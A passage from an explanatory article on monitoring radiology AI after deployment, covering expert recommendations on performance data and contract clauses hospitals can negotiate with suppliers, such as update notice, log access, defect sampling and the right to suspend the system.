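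According to these statements, the monitoring system should be available from the day the AI goes live, and hospitals should be able to see its data continuously. The manufacturer should also review the data every 6 to 12 months and present the results to its customers. The manufacturer should publish the AI's baseline accuracy with a measure of uncertainty, such as a 95% confidence interval. Without this baseline, a hospital that measures 85% sensitivity cannot tell whether the AI has declined from its approved level. Every hospital that uses a product should be able to request combined data from all the hospitals that use it.

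The panel wants each hospital to collect data through dedicated staff and partly automated systems instead of relying on individual doctors to volunteer reports. It also wants common technical standards, so that a hospital does not need a separate dashboard for each product. *Guiding AI in radiology*, an earlier paper from the society, suggests that the European Health Data Space, the EU's planned system for sharing health records, could eventually carry such data.

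These are expert opinions, and they give no sample sizes, defect limits or rules for switching an AI off. They also leave much of the measurement to the manufacturer, so a hospital that follows them should still count its own eligible studies and review its own random sample.

### What to put in the contract

Since the law leaves so much open, a hospital has to secure most of what it needs before it signs the contract for the AI, when it has the most bargaining power. The Royal College of Radiologists provides a list of questions for suppliers, and the hospital can turn the important ones into contract terms.

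The contract should require written notice of every update, for example 30 days in advance, with the new version number, a description of the changes and the supplier's test results. The hospital should also have the right to run the new version on stored scans first, and to return to the old one if the results are worse. An American hospital should ask for a copy of the predetermined change control plan, because the supplier can make updates under that plan without a new FDA submission, which might otherwise have alerted the hospital. The hospital should promise to tell the supplier about new scanners and upgrades to existing ones.

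Access to logs should cover each study, including when the AI received it, when it returned the result, the score, the threshold, the software version and any error message. If a separate company runs the platform, the contract must specify who holds these records. Luis and colleagues lost their data because of a 30-day limit, which is clearly too short. Even the AI Act's six months is too short for cancers that appear a year or two later. Scores and version numbers take up little space, so the hospital could keep them for several years.

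A clause that allows "no more than 10% defects" invites a dispute because it doesn't specify how to measure the rate. It would be better to specify the list of defects, the sample size and the acceptance number. Under the stricter rule suggested earlier, which allows up to 4 defects in a random sample of 80, a service with 2% defects would fail only about 2% of the time. The contract should also separate the supplier's faults from the hospital's. A supplier could reasonably refuse to pay for defects caused by badly configured machines or technicians' wrong settings, which caused many of the defects in the Celsus study.

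Two of the interviewed radiologists thought suppliers should compensate hospitals for providing performance data. Suppliers could offer a discount or pay for research time. This would help with the cost of audits, as long as the amount does not depend on the results.

Finally, the hospital needs the right to suspend the AI at once, without a penalty and without paying for the time it is off. The College lists temporary suspension among the responses to a rise in disagreement or a fall in sensitivity. The hospital should name the person who can suspend the AI at night or at the weekend, and agree on the audit the service must pass before it returns. There must also be enough radiologists to manage while the AI is off, so the right to suspend will be very hard to use if the hospital has already cut staff because of the time the AI saves.
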